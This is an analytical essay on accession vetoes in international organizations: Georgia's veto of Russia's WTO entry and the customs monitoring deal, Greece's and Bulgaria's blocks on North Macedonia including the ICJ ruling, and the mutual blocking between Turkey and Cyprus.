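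Each government described the dispute in terms that suited it. Arkady Dvorkovich, a Kremlin aide, said that Georgia's requirements had "nothing to do with the WTO at all" (Filatova, 2011, *Dvorkovich Says Georgia Could Ruin Christmas*). Georgia's ambassador in Geneva, Tchiaberashvili (2011), wrote in *Georgian Ambassador on WTO Deal with Russia* that the demands followed from WTO principles of transparency and uniform application of trade rules. He had a case, because some of the goods that entered the breakaway regions ended up in territory that Georgia controlled. Georgia also said it wanted to stop arms and drugs, and it did not ask to tax the imports.

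Still, most of the evidence points to territory. The wine ban was the clearest trade grievance, yet by 2011 an offer to lift part of it was not enough to end the veto. The final agreement does not mention wine. When Russia won approval that December, Georgian winemakers were planning to stay out of the Russian market because officials doubted that membership would guarantee fair treatment, according to The Moscow Times' *Georgian Wine Won't Flood Russia* (2011). Georgia's April 2008 demand that Russia loosen its ties with the regions went well beyond customs. By October 2011 Georgia was the only member still holding up Russia's entry, although many others traded with Russia far more.

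A real trade grievance probably led Georgia to veto Russia's entry in 2006, or at least gave it a respectable reason to do so. Georgia then maintained the veto because of the territorial dispute. Customs control was both a trade issue and a territorial one, so Georgia could press its territorial claim in WTO terms. Tchiaberashvili counts this framing among the reasons for Georgia's success.

### What the two governments signed

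The agreement between the Georgian and Russian governments, *Mechanism of customs administration and monitoring of trade in goods*, is ten pages long and names neither Abkhazia nor South Ossetia. It covers all trade in goods that enters or leaves three "trade corridors", which an annex defines only by map coordinates. The table follows the plain-language account in Civil Georgia's *Georgia-Russia WTO Deal in Details* (2011).

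| Corridor | Russian end | Route | Georgian end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near Adler, in Sochi | Along the Abkhaz coast | Zugdidi |
| 2 | Near the village of Nar, in North Ossetia | Through the Roki Tunnel and Tskhinvali, South Ossetia's main town | Gori |
| 3 | Zemo Larsi | The undisputed mountain crossing | Kazbegi |

Coordinates are an extreme form of status-neutral wording, which lets parties settle a practical matter without deciding who is right about sovereignty. Even the phrase "the Abkhaz section of the border" would have raised the question of whose border it was.

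Each corridor has a customs terminal at either end. The terminals for the first two corridors lie outside the breakaway regions, on land that both governments accept as Russian or Georgian. The plan put no monitors at the Psou river or the Roki Tunnel, so nobody had to decide whose officers belonged there.

Suppose a lorry takes flour from Russia to Gori along the second corridor. Before it reaches the Russian terminal, a shared electronic system holds the shipment's details, including its sender, recipient, weight, price, and entry and exit terminals. A neutral private company studies these data and may recommend an inspection, which Russian customs officers carry out under Russian law while the company's staff watch. The company also checks that the cargo has an electronic seal. A satellite tracker follows the lorry through South Ossetia. At the Georgian terminal, Georgian officers check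 it under Georgian law, again with the company present. Each government also sends monthly totals to the WTO's database, and the company audits them.

Switzerland acts as a neutral third party. It selects the company after consulting both governments, and the company answers to it. Georgia and Russia each sign a separate contract with the company and pay into a trust fund that Switzerland administers. Under the terms of reference, the company may not use Russian or Georgian citizens for its main tasks. A joint committee of the three countries supervises the arrangement. If one government accuses the other of a violation, three experts have a week to recommend a remedy, and after a month without a settlement either government can take the dispute to binding arbitration.

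Georgia's negotiators regarded the inclusion of the third corridor in the monitoring as a significant achievement, although that corridor was never in dispute. If the company had monitored only the routes through the breakaway regions, Russia could have claimed that it had one trade regime with Georgia, at Larsi, and another with two "third countries". Tchiaberashvili argued that a single mechanism for all three routes prevented Russia from making that claim.

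Russia drew the opposite conclusion from the arrangement. In December 2011 its foreign ministry spokesman, Alexander Lukashevich, said that reporting trade through the two regions would help to establish their borders with Georgia as customs borders, like the Russian-Georgian border at Larsi. Alexseev (2012) reports his remarks in a policy memo, *Crossing Borders, Validating Sovereignty*. Georgia took equal treatment to mean that all three routes crossed the Georgian-Russian border, while Russia took it to mean that all the borders involved were international. Both governments could sign because the text did not require either to give up its interpretation.

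Lukashevich also said that the agreement did not cover military shipments, that neither government was responsible for keeping the trackers working inside the two regions, and that Georgia had no right to see data that Russia chose to restrict. The agreement is unclear about Georgia's access to the data, the issue that had broken up the talks in October. It requires the company to keep shipment data strictly confidential, but also to report all its findings to the joint committee, on which Georgia sits. Crisis Group's *Abkhazia and South Ossetia* (2018) describes both governments as having access to the tracking data. On a stricter reading of the agreement, Georgia would learn the company's conclusions but little of the detail behind them.

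### Why Georgia settled

Georgia depended on the United States and the EU, and both wanted Russia in the WTO. In public, the United States protected Georgia's veto while limiting what Georgia could get for it. On 12 October 2011, four days after the talks collapsed, Michael McFaul, the nominee for ambassador to Moscow, told the US Senate that there was "no way to go around Georgia", according to Civil Georgia. But he also called the Swiss proposal fair and balanced and urged both sides to take the talks seriously. He had already said in April that any solution should not involve Georgian customs officers in the regions.

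It is unclear how hard Western governments pressed Georgia in private. OSW's *Russian-Georgian compromise allows Russia's accession to WTO* concluded that their attitude seemed to have been the key to Georgia's constructive approach. Two later events fit that view. After news of the compromise, the European Commission's president said that the EU would keep working towards a free trade area with Georgia. Early in 2012 President Obama thanked Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, and promised a free trade agreement, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Neither event proves a bargain, since governments also reward friends after the fact, and Tchiaberashvili had denied in September that the EU's trade offer was connected with the WTO. The claim that American trade officials tried to get Republican senators to press Georgia rests on weaker evidence, an ABC News report relayed by The Prisoner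 of the Caucasus (2011), a personal blog.

The other possible source of pressure was the two-thirds vote that the WTO's treaty allows. Russia's chief negotiator, Maxim Medvedkov, had raised the possibility of entry without Georgia's consent as early as December 2007, according to Alkhazashvili's *Russia hopes to join WTO without Georgia’s assent*. Foreign minister Sergey Lavrov raised it again in April 2011. Georgia's foreign minister called this "a pure bluff and blackmail" in The Moscow Times' *Georgia Slams Lavrov Comment* (2011). In September, Tchiaberashvili accused Russian negotiators of openly threatening to bypass the working party and seek a majority at the December conference. A Russian source denied it, according to Reuters' *Georgia says Russia threatens to ignore WTO veto* (2011).

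Russia's threat to join by a vote, over Georgia's objection, was probably a bluff. According to Civil Georgia's *Lavrov Says Russia Can Join WTO Bypassing Georgia* (2011), Russia needed the votes of 102 of the 153 members, which would have been hard to get even for an applicant with few enemies because small delegations often missed General Council meetings. The United States had told Russia it opposed a vote, and the WTO's spokesman said every member government regarded consensus as the way to make decisions.

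The threat may still have influenced how Georgia behaved. Tchiaberashvili wrote that Russia kept trying to portray Georgia as capricious so that other members would agree to bypass it, and that using a veto without good justification can damage a member's reputation. Refusing the Swiss text after Washington had praised the mediators' proposal would have made that portrayal more convincing. This is a plausible reason for Georgia to have settled in October, but it is an inference.

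A simpler explanation, which doesn't require secret pressure, is that Georgia got much of what it was still asking for. Its foreign ministry maintained that the agreement contained every monitoring element it had demanded from the start, according to The Messenger's *Georgia’s MFA releases statement on Russia’s accession to the WTO* (2011). That claim overlooks Georgia's earlier wish to have its own officers at the crossings, but Russia also made a real concession by accepting international monitors at terminals on its own soil. Russia also took longer than Georgia to accept the final text.

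### What became of the monitoring

Russia got its membership, while Georgia got a signed agreement that did not weaken its claim to the two regions, some goodwill in Washington and Brussels, and a promise of monitoring. OSW doubted from the start that the monitoring would be very effective and noted that it would not restore Georgian control over the regions.

The timing favoured Russia. The agreement took effect on the day Russia joined the WTO, so Russia's obligations began just as Georgia's veto ended. The agreement also set no deadline for the two contracts the company needed before starting work.

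Switzerland chose the inspection company SGS in 2012. Drafting the contract took up 2013 and 2014, and the three governments met to review it in 2015. According to Khatiashvili (2016), Georgia finished its version in early 2016, but Russia still had points to clarify that autumn. Khatiashvili's account, *Negotiations between Georgia and Russian Federation about the World Trade Organization (WTO)*, draws on a reply from Georgia's foreign ministry.

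A landslide in November 2016 revived the project by closing the mountain road to the Larsi crossing. Lorries queued for a month while their cargo spoiled, and businesses in Russia and Georgia then lobbied for the route through South Ossetia. Armenia, which relies on Georgian roads to reach Russia, supported them. Georgia signed its contract with SGS on 19 December 2017, and Russia signed on 18 May 2018, as Civil Georgia's *Moscow Signs Contracts on Georgia-Russia Trade Monitoring* reported.

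The contracts still did not open the corridor. Crisis Group found that the negotiators had agreed on every practical issue except two, both concerning South Ossetia's status. Georgia insisted that its trade with South Ossetia was domestic and should not be monitored, and Russia seemed willing to consider that. The harder issue was who would check passports and cargo where the road enters South Ossetia from Russia. Georgia wanted all cargo to go through its own customs, at least by online registration, and would not let South Ossetian officials do the checks. Russia rejected Georgian customs control because it would undermine Russia's recognition of South Ossetia. Status-neutral wording had made the 2011 agreement possible but postponed this dispute. The text required customs officers to apply "the respective national law" without specifying whose law applied between the terminals.

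Neither government was in much of a hurry to implement the agreement. The Georgian Dream party, which won power in 2012, at first saw little merit in its predecessor's agreement, and Russia had already joined the WTO, according to the Georgian Institute of Politics analysis *Russian-Georgian WTO Agreement* (2019). Georgian officials told Crisis Group in private that their foreign ministry saw the corridors mainly as a political tool. If the monitors registered little cargo from Russia, Georgia could complain at the WTO that Russia was acting in bad faith.

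The first working group under the agreement met in March 2019. By that August, nearly eight years after the signing, the monitoring had still not begun, and there is no sign that it has started since. Lorries use the Larsi crossing, which operates as an ordinary border post.

Russia has continued to treat Abkhazia as a separate customs authority. On 25 September 2026 the two signed a protocol on recognising each other's customs checks electronically, according to the Abkhaz state news agency Apsnypress's *ГТК Абхазии и ФТС России подписали Протокол о взаимном признании результатов* (2026). Trade between Russia and Georgia has grown anyway. At talks in Minsk that November, Russian officials described steps to bring in more Georgian wine, and the two sides agreed on extra permits for lorries, according to Vesti.az's *МИД РФ*.

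## Greece, Bulgaria and North Macedonia

The customs agreement between Georgia and Russia left out disputed place names. Greece and North Macedonia could not do the same, because their dispute was about North Macedonia's own name.

When Yugoslavia broke up in 1991, its southernmost republic declared independence as the Republic of Macedonia. Macedonia is also a historical region, and a large part of it lies in northern Greece. Greek governments saw the name as a claim to that land and its history. The new state applied to join the UN in July 1992. In January 1993 Greece announced that it would oppose the application until the two countries had settled the matter, according to the International Court of Justice's 2011 judgment in *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995*.

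Greece could not block the application alone, since it is not a permanent member of the Security Council, but the Council took its objection into account. Resolution 817 of 7 April 1993 recommended admitting the state under the provisional name "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia", to be used within the UN until the two countries agreed on a name. This allowed the General Assembly to admit the country the next day, while the dispute continued. The resolution did not make clear whether the country itself had to use the provisional name or only the UN did.

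Outside the UN, the new state failed to join several organizations that Greece already belonged to, and in February 1994 Greece restricted trade with it. The two governments then negotiated the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995, which refers to them as "the Party of the First Part" and "the Party of the Second Part" to avoid any contested name. Greece recognised its neighbour as an independent state, the neighbour removed the symbol from its flag, and both agreed to keep negotiating over the name under UN auspices.

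In Article 11, Greece agreed not to object to its neighbour's applications to, or membership of, any organization that Greece belonged to. It kept the right to object if the organization was going to call the country anything other than the provisional name. Another article let either government take disputes about the accord to the International Court of Justice, except the dispute over the name.

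Greece kept its promise for more than twelve years and did not object as North Macedonia joined at least fifteen organizations of which Greece was a member. North Macedonia also entered NATO's two preparatory programmes, the Partnership for Peace in 1995 and the Membership Action Plan in 1999.

### The Bucharest summit

NATO's leaders were due to decide on new invitations in Bucharest in April 2008. In 2007 Greece sent the other allies a memorandum describing a solution to the name dispute as "the decisive criterion" for its agreement. Greece's prime minister repeated this in parliament in February 2008 and at least three more times in March. In March the foreign minister also said that Greece would block North Macedonia's accession if there was no compromise.

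By then the two sides' positions were fairly close. In September 2007 Greece had dropped its opposition to any name containing the word Macedonia and said it would accept a compound one. In March 2008 the UN mediator proposed "Republic of Macedonia (Skopje)", after the capital, for use everywhere. The government in Skopje said it was willing to put it to a referendum, but Greece rejected the name.

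On 3 April the allies postponed North Macedonia's invitation until there was a mutually acceptable solution to the name issue. The Greek prime minister told the public that North Macedonia was staying out because of Greece's veto. Such statements left a written record of Greece's objection, which North Macedonia's government challenged in court that November.

### The 2011 judgment

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. Greece had done so in the Interim Accord but gave four reasons why the Court should not hear this case.

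| Greece's objection | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| The case was really about the name, which the accord kept out of court. | The accord excluded only the choice of a final name. Whether Greece had kept its promise not to object was a different question. |
| NATO took the decision collectively, and the other allies were not parties to the case. | The case concerned what Greece itself did before the decision. The Court could judge that without judging NATO. |
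| A ruling could not change NATO's decision, so it would have no effect. | The applicant had not asked the Court to change it. The accord was still in force and the application still open, so a ruling would affect both countries' rights. |
| A ruling would interfere with the UN talks on the name. | The two governments had put the duty to negotiate and the Court's role into the same agreement. |

The judges accepted jurisdiction by fourteen votes to two and then considered whether Greece had objected. Greece argued that an objection requires a specific negative act, such as a vote against the applicant, and that withholding support in a consensus process does not count. NATO had held no vote, and the allies had agreed on the outcome.

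The Court replied that nothing in Article 11 confined the promise to organizations that vote. Because the promise concerned Greece's conduct, it did not matter how far Greece's objection had caused NATO's decision. Greece's memorandum, speeches and post-summit letters were enough to show that it had objected. Without this reasoning, a promise not to object would have had little effect in organizations that decide by consensus.

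The finding against Greece still depended on its openness about its objection. In *Legality of Veto to NATO Accession*, a comment from the week of the judgment, the international lawyer Tzanakopoulos points out that Greece could easily have presented the decision as the alliance's, since there was no open voting and quiet lobbying would have been extremely hard to prove. A more discreet government might have blocked the same invitation and won the case.

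Greece's next defence relied on the exception in its promise. NATO would have used the provisional name, but the applicant intended to call itself the Republic of Macedonia inside the alliance, and Greece argued that this was enough to permit an objection. The Court disagreed. The accord was explicit where it required the country to change its behaviour, as with the flag, and it contained no such requirement about what the country called itself. Under a memorandum that accompanied the accord, the country was even expected to use "Republic of Macedonia" in its dealings with Greece. The country had also kept using that name in the organizations it joined after 1995. Greece could show that it had complained in only one of them, the Council of Europe, and it first did so nine years after the country's admission.

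Greece also cited Article 22, under which the accord did not infringe on either country's rights and duties under other treaties. It argued that, as a NATO member, it had a duty to judge whether each applicant met the alliance's criteria, which included good neighbourly relations. The Court found nothing in the North Atlantic Treaty that obliged Greece to object. Every member normally has a right to a view on admissions, so letting that right prevail would have made Greece's promise not to object meaningless. Tzanakopoulos is not fully persuaded, since Article 22 mentions rights as well as duties.

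Finally, Greece argued that its neighbour had broken the accord first. Its complaints included bad faith in the name talks, hostile school textbooks and the renaming of Skopje's airport. The Court upheld only one complaint, that an army regiment had used the banned flag symbol in 2004. That use ended the same year, and Greece could not show that its 2008 objection was a response to it.

The Court found by fifteen votes to one that Greece had broken its promise. Only the judge Greece had chosen for the case dissented. But the Court declined to order Greece to stop objecting in future, reasoning that a state normally does not repeat conduct the Court has declared wrongful, and that its good faith must be presumed. The judge chosen by the applicant cast the only vote against this part of the ruling.

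The Court did not decide whether Greece could have objected on grounds unrelated to the name, such as the state of the applicant's army, because Greece had not raised any such grounds. It also did not decide whether Greece could object if other countries were going to use the name "Republic of Macedonia" inside an organization. It avoided ruling on whether international law, apart from the established rules, lets a state suspend a treaty obligation when the other party has broken a corresponding one.

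The question of other grounds matters most for future cases, because an incumbent that has promised not to object over one dispute could give a different reason. The judgment also enforced a promise that Greece had chosen to make, so it does not limit incumbents that have made no such promise. The Court's 1948 advisory opinion on UN admission, by contrast, applies to every UN member.

### Why the ruling did not open NATO's door

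NATO's secretary general responded that the ruling did not affect the Bucharest decision and that an invitation would follow once the name issue was resolved. The allies had repeated that condition at meetings after Bucharest, so it was the policy of the whole alliance. They would have needed Greece's agreement to drop it, and both governments accepted that the accord did not require Greece to actively support its neighbour. The Court had jurisdiction over Greece's conduct but not over NATO, which was not a party to the case.

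An order against Greece would probably not have helped either. Tzanakopoulos argues that only NATO, under its own rules, could issue the invitation, whatever the Court told Greece to do. UN News' *Greece breached accord with former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* reported that the UN mediator, Matthew Nimetz, urged both governments to treat the ruling as an opportunity to try again to reach a settlement.

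That attempt took more than six years to succeed. A government more willing to compromise came to power in Skopje in 2017, and the two countries signed the Prespa Agreement on 17 June 2018. Under the agreement, the country would become the Republic of North Macedonia at home as well as abroad, and Greece would stop objecting to its membership of international organizations. The language would still be called Macedonian. The two governments also used status-neutral wording to record that they understood "Macedonia" to refer to different histories. The new name, however, was a straightforward concession by the applicant.

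NATO invited North Macedonia to accession talks in July 2018. In January 2019 the country's parliament amended the constitution with 81 of 120 votes, one more than required, and the Greek parliament approved the Prespa agreement two weeks later. North Macedonia joined NATO on 27 March 2020, almost twelve years after the Bucharest summit.

### Bulgaria's block

The EU seemed ready to follow. North Macedonia had been a candidate since 2005, but Greek opposition kept it from starting accession talks for many years. After Prespa, Brzowzski and Taylor report on the Albanian news site Exit, France held up both North Macedonia and Albania until the EU changed its enlargement method. France objected to EU procedure, not to either applicant. On 25 March 2020, two days before North Macedonia entered NATO, the member states agreed to open talks with both countries.

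Bulgaria then blocked the negotiating framework, the document that sets out how the EU will conduct accession talks. The members had to approve it unanimously before the talks could begin. Bulgaria regards Macedonian as a form of Bulgarian, and it objects to how North Macedonia presents the region's history and treats people who identify as Bulgarian. Like Greece, Bulgaria was asking North Macedonia to change how it described itself.

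The block lasted until France mediated a compromise in the summer of 2022. On 24 June, Bulgaria's parliament authorised its government to proceed, according to The Sofia Globe's *Signing with Bulgaria means step forward towards N Macedonia’s EU talks*. Under the compromise, North Macedonia would amend its constitution to recognise a Bulgarian minority, and Bulgaria would not have to recognise the Macedonian language. The parliament in Skopje backed the deal with 68 of 120 votes after the opposition walked out, according to EU Reporter. That was enough for a political declaration but twelve short of the two-thirds majority the government needed to amend the constitution as it had agreed.

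North Macedonia had obtained changes to the French proposal before accepting it. According to MIA, the country's state news agency, the revised version kept historical issues out of the negotiating framework. It also allowed the EU to start screening, in which it compares the applicant's laws with EU law, before North Macedonia amended its constitution. The amendment would add Croats and Montenegrins as well as Bulgarians to the peoples listed in the constitution. The foreign minister, Bujar Osmani, told MIA that this was nothing new, because Croatia had put 25 communities into its constitution before it joined the EU.

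The opposition was not reassured by the deal. According to European Newsroom, its protests in July 2022 turned violent on some days, and one critic said the deal meant rewriting school books and accepting that Macedonian was a dialect of Bulgarian. The deal's text did not require North Macedonia to accept Bulgaria's view of the language, or Bulgaria to give it up. After the country's change of name, many people were unwilling to accept this ambiguity.

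### How the demand became an EU condition

Bulgaria's demand became an EU condition in three days. On 17 July 2022, Bulgaria and North Macedonia signed a protocol agreeing that the EU would complete the opening of the talks at a second conference, to be held only after the constitutional amendment was in force. Osmani maintained that his government was only agreeing that the second conference would wait until parliament had acted, not making a promise on parliament's behalf.

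The next day the EU's member states approved the negotiating framework. In the accompanying conclusions, the Council of the EU made Bulgaria's bilateral demand part of the EU's accession process. It welcomed North Macedonia's intention to include in its constitution citizens who belong to other peoples, "such as Bulgarians", and said that strengthening minorities' equal rights would help the country meet the Copenhagen criteria, the EU's basic political conditions for membership.

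On 19 July the EU held its first conferences with both applicants. It "opened accession negotiations" with Albania (Council of the EU, *Intergovernmental Conference at Ministerial level on the Accession of Albania*, 2022) but only "started the opening phase" with North Macedonia (Council of the EU, *Intergovernmental Conference at Ministerial level on the Accession of North Macedonia*, 2022). In its statement to the North Macedonian delegation, published by the Council of the EU (2022), the EU promised to hold the next conference as soon as the constitutional changes were complete, with no "additional political decision". The Council of the EU's *General EU Position* (2022) already contains the opening remarks for that conference, which had still not taken place by December 2026.

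The arrangement also restrains Bulgaria. Under the EU's own text, the second conference should follow automatically if the amendment takes effect, so Bulgaria would lose one opportunity for a veto. But it will still have a vote on the later steps, including the opening of each cluster of negotiating chapters.

Subotić and Cvetanova (2025) conclude in *Reining in the Enlargement Vetoes* that replacing unanimity with a qualified majority for some steps in the accession talks would do nothing for North Macedonia at this stage, because Bulgaria's condition is already part of the country's negotiating framework. Every member agreed to include it in 2022, and a new voting rule would apply only to future decisions. The members could rewrite the framework, but that would again require consensus, including Bulgaria's agreement.

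Bulgaria's demand is harder to classify as unrelated to the conditions of membership. Protecting minorities is one of those conditions, so Bulgaria has a better argument than Greece had when it made NATO membership depend on the country's name. But EU members had agreed in March 2020 to open talks without asking for this amendment. Only Bulgaria then insisted on it, and it wanted the amendment to name ethnic Bulgarians. The demand began as an unrelated dispute, by the test of whether an incumbent with no stake would have raised the same objection. Since July 2022 it has also been a formal EU requirement, and other members now defend it as one.

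### The deadlock in 2026

The party that had opposed the deal won the 2024 election, and its leader, Hristijan Mickoski, became prime minister. At a meeting in June 2026, António Costa, who chairs the EU leaders' summits, told him several times that North Macedonia had to carry out its agreement with Bulgaria, according to the Bulgarian news site Mediapool. Mickoski replied that he would not support the amendment without guarantees that no further conditions would follow, the Belgrade newspaper Politika reported that week.

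In September Mickoski offered a compromise. Parliament would amend the constitution, but the amendment would take effect only after every member state had ratified North Macedonia's accession treaty, according to DTT-NET's *North Macedonia’s PM ready to change Constitution imposed by Bulgaria* (2026). This would protect North Macedonia from further demands, but Bulgaria would have to approve every stage of the accession before the amendment took effect, and a later parliament might repeal it before then. The offer also conflicts with the 2022 protocol, which requires the amendment to be in force before the talks fully open.

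Another dispute is over an action plan on minority rights, which would set deadlines and responsibilities for matters such as schooling in minority languages and jobs in public administration. Mickoski said in June that, unofficially, 26 of the 27 member states had accepted the plan, according to the Skopje news site MKD.mk. In October he said that all 27 had to accept it before work on the amendment could begin, as Republika English's *The importance of the minority rights action plan* (2026) reported. If that is right, Bulgaria can veto the plan and so stop North Macedonia from even starting work on the constitutional change that Bulgaria demands. But the claim also suits a prime minister who does not want to hold the vote.

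Neither side changed its position in the autumn. On 6 November Mickoski said his stance on the amendment was the same, according to Republika English's *Mickoski* (2026). Later that month President Gordana Siljanovska-Davkova said that anyone who claimed the dispute was only about the amendment was being insincere. She called for strict EU rules to keep bilateral issues unrelated to the accession criteria out of the negotiations, and for guarantees that meeting the agreed conditions would bring real progress, according to Republika English's *Siljanovska* (2026).

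Vreme's *Severna Makedonija i EU* (2026) noted that Montenegro and Albania were moving closer to membership, while North Macedonia had not opened a single cluster. In early December, Jutarnji list's *Jedna rečenica u ustavu, šest godina blokade* (2026) described the action plan as a test of trust that had to come before both the amendment and the first cluster.

### Did the veto settle anything?

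On one reading, Greece's veto worked and ended a dispute that had lasted 27 years. The government in Skopje had little reason to change the country's name except to get into NATO and the EU, and Greece could keep it out of both. Greece made a similar argument to the Court, saying that a ruling against it would remove any incentive for its neighbour to negotiate. The bargain also held in NATO. After the country changed its name, Greece lifted its veto and the remaining allies ratified the accession, including Bulgaria, which could have made its own demands at that point.

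The timing fits this reading less well. The two governments settled ten years after the veto, and only after power had changed hands in Skopje. The Prespa name is also fairly close to the one Greece rejected in March 2008, which was another compound name for use everywhere. Voters might have rejected that name in a referendum, and its "(Skopje)" would have been easier to drop in everyday speech than "North". Still, Greece may have been able to get a comparable settlement before it used its veto. The veto probably gave Skopje a lasting reason to settle, but it does not explain why the settlement took until 2018, and it may have made Greece less willing to accept an earlier offer.

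North Macedonia's settlement with Greece more likely exposed Bulgaria's objection than created it. The order of events does fit the view that the settlement encouraged Bulgaria to try the same thing, and Bulgaria had seen North Macedonia amend its constitution under pressure. But Bulgaria's quarrel was older than the settlement, the Prespa Agreement. Ten months before it, in August 2017, Bulgaria and its neighbour had signed a friendship treaty that set up a joint commission on history. Bulgaria also had no need to block the EU talks while Greece was blocking them.

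The effect on North Macedonia is clearer. It changed its name partly to start EU talks, but more than eight years after the Prespa agreement, substantive talks have not begun. Mickoski's demand for guarantees is unsurprising, since the country made concessions to Greece and now faces objections from Bulgaria.

The Prespa agreement got North Macedonia into NATO but not the EU, largely because EU accession had more steps left. Once Greece agreed to the NATO invitation, the allies only had to sign and ratify a protocol. In the EU, most of the veto points still lie ahead, and the constitutional amendment Bulgaria demands would only get North Macedonia to the start of the talks.

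## Turkey and Cyprus: blocking across several organizations

Turkey and Cyprus have been blocking each other for more than twenty years, Turkey mainly in NATO and the OECD and Cyprus in the EU. Turkey disputes the Cypriot government's right to represent the island, so Cyprus has no concession to offer comparable to the name change that allowed North Macedonia to satisfy Greece.

Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960 under a constitution that shared power between its Greek Cypriot majority and Turkish Cypriot minority, but the two communities stopped governing together within four years. In 1974 supporters of union with Greece staged a coup, Turkey invaded, and the island split in two. Turkey still keeps more than 35,000 troops in the north, according to the Prince George Citizen's *Cyprus could become a member of NATO when conditions permit*. In 1983 the Turkish Cypriots declared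 a state there that only Turkey recognises. Every UN member except Turkey recognises the Republic of Cyprus, whose government controls the south.

In April 2004 the Turkish Cypriots voted for a UN plan to reunite the island, and the Greek Cypriots voted against it. The Republic of Cyprus joined the EU a week later anyway. Turkey had no say because it was not an EU member. The Turkish Cypriot foreign ministry still argues that this admission broke the EU's own rules, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish Cypriots reject EU report as biased* (2026).

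Turkey sets out its position in a note that accompanies the word "Cyprus" in OECD publications, including OECD (2026). It maintains that no single authority represents both Turkish and Greek Cypriots, and says it will keep to that view until there is a lasting and fair solution through the UN. It now wants a two-state solution. The Republic of Cyprus considers itself the island's only lawful government and wants a federation, as UN resolutions envisage. Its president, Nikos Christodoulides, argues that European incentives are the only effective means of encouraging a settlement, according to Kiprinform's *Christodoulides links Turkey-EU progress to tangible movement on Cyprus issue* (2026).

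### Where Turkey keeps Cyprus out

The OECD admits a country only by a unanimous decision of its Council. According to the European Commission's *Türkiye 2025 Report* (2025), Turkey was still vetoing Cyprus's applications to the OECD and several other organizations in the year to September 2025. The Commission is not neutral, since Cyprus is an EU member, but Turkey's own note on the name "Cyprus" makes the report of a veto credible. The note does not mention membership, but its reasoning would also rule out giving the Republic of Cyprus a seat. Cyprus was still not an OECD member in 2026.

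The best evidence on the export-control groups comes from leaked or released American diplomatic cables. The cables are good evidence of what Turkish officials told American diplomats at the time, but weaker evidence of why Turkey acted.

The Wassenaar Arrangement admits members by consensus. In December 2004 Bülent Meriç, a senior arms-control official in Ankara, told an American adviser that members should judge each applicant by what it could contribute, not admit it just because it belonged to an unrelated organization such as the EU. He said Turkey would probably keep its stance on Cyprus's application unless somebody showed how Wassenaar would benefit. *Wassenaar Membership Expansion*, the US Embassy Ankara cable reporting the conversation, also says that members expected to start a silence procedure in February. Under this procedure, a proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline.

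This objection has some basis in Wassenaar's published membership factors, which include an applicant's ability to contribute. But Malta, which is an even smaller island and joined the EU on the same day as Cyprus, is a member, while Cyprus is still the only EU country outside Wassenaar. The American diplomats did not expect merit to decide the matter either. They noted that European governments were pressing Turkey to drop its opposition before an EU summit on 17 December, and that how the summit handled Cyprus might affect Turkey's willingness to consider what Cyprus could contribute.

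Turkish officials were franker about the Missile Technology Control Regime, which also works by consensus. On 17 October 2008 Mustafa Yurdakul, who headed a non-proliferation section at the foreign ministry, called in American diplomats to object to a plan for technical outreach to countries outside the regime. He wanted the members to choose those countries case by case. When the Americans asked whether this had to do with Cyprus, he acknowledged that outreach to Cyprus, and its possible membership, would be "politically problematic" for Turkey. US Embassy Ankara's *Turkey Opposes Blanket MTCR Outreach, Concerned About Cyprus* (2008) records the exchange.

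The cable shows that Turkey intended to resist, but it does not describe a veto of an actual application. Cyprus's absence from the regime in 2026 is weaker evidence of a Turkish block than its absence from Wassenaar, because several other EU members, including Romania and Slovakia, have not joined the regime either.

NATO's Partnership for Peace is a programme of military cooperation with countries outside the alliance, and the allies decide by consensus whom to let in. Politis' *Cyprus EU Presidency Sparks Anxiety Over Europe’s Defence Agenda* describes the programme as a step towards full membership and says Turkey has blocked Cyprus from joining it for years. Turkey's stated reasons concern full membership. In November 2024, unnamed defence ministry officials told the state news agency Anadolu that a Cypriot bid to join NATO would upset a "delicate balance" on the island and damage any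 peace talks.

Cyprus has since become keener to join NATO. After drone attacks linked to the Iran war, Christodoulides said his country would apply "tomorrow" if it could, but that Turkey's position made this impossible for now, according to Turkish Minute's *Turkey looms over Cyprus’s NATO path as Nicosia revives membership push*. The prospect of a veto can thus keep a country from applying, and the objector then leaves no written record like the one that helped decide the case against Greece in The Hague.

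The American diplomats who met Yurdakul thought all this followed from a general Turkish policy of opposing Cyprus's membership in, or even contact with, any organization that Turkey belonged to and Cyprus did not. They also cited the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism. Turkey hosted the initiative's second meeting in February 2007 but sharply scaled back its involvement after Cyprus joined.

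Turkey is less able to exclude Cyprus from organizations it already belongs to. In 2026 Turkey hosted COP31, the annual UN climate summit, and did not invite Cyprus to two preparatory meetings in New York and Tokyo. Abnett and Gumrukcu (2026) reported in *EU warns Turkey over 'unacceptable' snub of Cyprus in climate summit preparations* that the EU rebuked Turkey. But Cyprus Mail's *Republic ‘only recognised Cyprus state at Cop31’* (2026) reported that Christodoulides took part in the summit in Antalya in November and spoke for Cyprus. The difference is probably that Turkey controlled the guest list for the preparatory meetings, whereas Cyprus has a seat at the summit as a party to the UN climate treaty, which any UN member may join.

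### What Cyprus holds up in return

Turkey began accession talks with the EU in 2005. It already had a customs union with the EU, and that July it signed an Additional Protocol extending it to the ten countries that had joined in 2004, including Cyprus. But Turkey kept its ports and airports closed to traffic from Cyprus. In December 2006 the EU's members suspended talks on eight of the 35 negotiating chapters over this and agreed not to conclude any of the others until Turkey complied. Three years later Cyprus announced that it would block six more on its own, including those on energy and on the judiciary and fundamental rights.

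The joint suspension seems related to Turkey's fitness for membership. An applicant that refuses to trade on equal terms with one member is not applying the customs union, and a member with no stake in Cyprus could reasonably object to that. The European Commission found in 2025 that Turkey had still not fully carried out the protocol. Cyprus's own demands go further and extend to the settlement of the conflict itself. In November 2025 it said Turkey must drop its insistence on two states to advance its EU bid, according to Reuters' *Cyprus urges Turkey to drop two-state demand to advance EU bid* (2025).

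The other members have adopted much of this as their own position, as they did with Bulgaria's demand on North Macedonia. In its negotiating framework for Turkey, the EU expects the country to actively support the UN talks. In its response to the *2025 Commission report on Türkiye*, the European Parliament holds that accession depends on normal relations with every member state. Christodoulides told the Greek newspaper Kathimerini in June 2026 that his government had worked to get the link between Cyprus and EU–Turkey relations into the conclusions of EU summits.

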